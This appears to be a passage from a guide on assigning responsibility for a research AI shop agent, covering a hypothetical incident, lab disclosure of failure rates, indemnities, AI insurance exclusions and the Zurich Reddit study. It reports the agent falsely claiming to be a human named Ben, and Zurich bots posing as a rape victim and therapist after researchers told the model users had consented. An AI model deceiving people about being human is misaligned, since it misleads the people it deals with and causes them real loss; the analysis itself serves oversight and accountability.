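On the twelfth day, a new employee at a stationery wholesaler asks whether she is dealing with a real person. She hasn't seen the first message, which disclosed that the sender was an AI. At 11:20 the agent replies that its name is Ben and that it has managed the shop for two years. Reassured, she starts printing £240 worth of notebooks with the shop's name on them.

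Price reads the reply at noon, stops the agent and finds the notebooks on the list of open dealings. He phones the wholesaler to correct the lie, but the printing is finished and nobody else will buy the notebooks. Keller tells Holt and Moreau that afternoon, checks her copy of the log and pays the £240 from the reserve.

She can then work out who should finally bear the cost. Holt's scaffold enforced her limits exactly, and they required approval only for first messages. Moreau had told her that the model sometimes claimed to be human, and she could have asked Holt to make the scaffold give a fixed answer when someone asked whether it was. The group therefore bears the cost. If she had asked for the fixed answer and it had failed, Holt would owe her reimbursement. If the lab had known of the problem and kept quiet, the lab would owe it.

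Before reopening the shop, Keller adds the fixed sentence and Holt tests it on 50 ways of asking the question.

### What the lab must disclose, and what happens when it updates the model

Suppose the lab had asked the model 400 times, in simulated emails from suppliers, whether it was human, and it had said yes six times. Even at that 1.5% failure rate, if suppliers ask 40 times in six weeks and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one lie is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%. Keller needs the rate from the lab to do this calculation.

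Labs have reasons to hesitate before sharing how often a model misbehaves. A rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another, and critics may quote it without the context. Shavit and colleagues also note that a developer can't guarantee how its model will behave. But a measured rate is not a guarantee, and the lab can supply it in confidence, along with the model version, the set-up and the number of runs. The group should name the half-dozen behaviours most likely to harm outsiders, and the lab should give a rate for each or write "not tested", so the group knows to run its own test. The lab also benefits, because a customer who knew the rate has a much weaker case against the lab.

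Those figures apply only to the version the lab tested. The lab may have to withdraw that version during the run, for example because of a security flaw. The agreement should let the lab cut off access at once but not substitute another model without consent. The shop would stay closed until the group had repeated its checks, and the parties should decide beforehand who pays for the lost days.

If the new version answers the question 200 times without claiming to be human, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the same as the old version's, so Keller should keep the fixed sentence.

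### Indemnities and insurance

Under a one-way indemnity, the research group would promise to cover claims against the lab and the contractor. This arrangement is defensible when a lab rents its model at a standard price to a customer whose plans it doesn't know. It is a poor fit for the shop, because the lab and the contractor know the plan and have their own duties. If the group paid for every failure, the lab would lose little by withholding its test results.

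The parties can add a mutual indemnity based on the table, with each covering claims to the extent that they arise from a failure in its own lines. Suppose a later mistake costs a supplier £9,000, and an arbitrator attributes two-thirds of the loss to the contractor's broken approval step and one-third to the group's prompt. The group pays the supplier £9,000 and recovers £6,000 from the contractor. The parties may argue about the fractions, and the arbitration could cost more than the claim, so they could agree to ignore claims under, say, £1,000.

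An opinion article in Observer warns executives that a vendor's indemnity is almost certainly capped. Even an uncapped indemnity depends on the vendor's ability to pay, so a small contractor should show that it has insurance to cover what it promises.

Until recently, many policies covered AI without mentioning it, which insurers call "silent" coverage. Insurers are now adding exclusions. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an AI exclusion for general liability policies. These policies typically cover injuries, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as libel. Policyholder Pulse notes that the new wording is optional, so two similar companies may have quite different coverage.

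Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three ISO exclusions for generative AI and a broader one from the insurer Berkley. These exclusions would affect different claims.

| Harm | Policy that might pay | Exclusion to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking agent burns a baker | The experimenter's general liability policy | CG 40 47 |
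| The baker claims against the company that sold the faulty scaffold | That company's cover for its products | CG 35 08 |
| A shop agent writes that a rival sells stolen goods | The libel section of a general liability policy | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| A wholesaler prints notebooks it can't sell | Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes | Berkley's absolute AI exclusion |

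The wording of these exclusions is open to dispute. In the second row, the scaffold company could say that an ordinary software bug caused the burn, not generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, says no leading case has shown how courts will read the exclusions. In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers had adopted them.

Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, defends the exclusions by arguing that without them some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all. McMullin expects that other insurers may cover AI for a higher premium. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, advises that cyber and technology policies may also pay for some losses. Keller should describe the shop to the university's insurer and ask for a written answer on each kind of harm. If the insurer won't cover the wholesaler's loss, the group's only protection is the £5,000 reserve, and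 she may want a lower limit on orders.

### What an ethics committee can assign

Ethics approval doesn't always settle who is responsible, though university researchers may assume it does. It didn't in a University of Zurich study that ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers used language models to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose 3.8 million users post opinions and invite others to change them. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 13 accounts posted about 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. One account claimed to belong to a rape victim.

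The researchers also had a model infer users' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. In the prompt, which 404 Media reproduced in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. A lab's safeguards offer little protection when the experimenter lies to the model about consent.

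The researchers told the forum's moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and quoted an approval number. But the university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers were responsible for the project. Despite the advice, they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

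The moderators' announcement, archived in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), adds that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments in their application to personalised ones without consulting the committee. Researchers in Melbourne also criticise that change in Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*.

The moderators objected first and said they would have refused permission. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real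 manipulators give no warning. This is a serious argument against telling each user in advance, but it doesn't justify hiding the study from the moderators.

The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews. Forum users had confided in or argued with invented people, and volunteer moderators had to pursue the complaint and tell users what had happened. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated.

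It was also hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for the study. The university said the researchers were responsible but wouldn't name them, and the researchers referred 404 Media's questions to the university. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch she didn't know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would have checked before allowing a study without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should justify the study. The researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school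 before studying its pupils.

Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist. But the researchers say they reviewed every comment by hand, so they had a chance to notice what the committee couldn't predict. A committee can set conditions before a study and require new approval if the plan changes, but someone on the project has to enforce those conditions each day.

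For the shop, a committee could require a notice at the door, the building manager's permission and a new application if Keller changes the agent's goal. It can't make Moreau keep the model's version fixed or make the contractor pay the wholesaler. It might not consider the wholesaler if it counts only the shop's customers as research participants, so Keller should ask it about suppliers.

### Signs of a bad allocation

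A table that assigns every duty to someone can still fail, most often because it gives somebody a duty without the power to perform it. If Price were listed as responsible for monitoring but had to phone Holt before stopping the agent, the listing would mainly give the others someone to blame. Approval can also become a formality. Hvizdalova suspects a rubber stamp when people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, but a high approval rate may also mean that the agent is good. A better test is to slip 20 plainly unacceptable drafts into the queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

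Two parties may each rely on the other. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) explains that *Simple Chat*, a tool for putting language models into online studies, has no safety filter of its own and relies entirely on the model provider's. A provider may in turn expect its customer to check the outputs, as Anthropic does in its terms. A research team that read neither document could easily believe that somebody was checking the outputs. The remedy is to ask each party separately, before anyone signs, who performs each duty and how, and then compare the answers.

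The third fault is leaving outsiders with no person to contact. A project can have a supervisor, a security officer and ethics approval while emails from strangers go to an inbox that only the agent reads. To test for this, someone outside the project can email the agent on a Friday evening, complain that it has lied, and time how long a person takes to reply.
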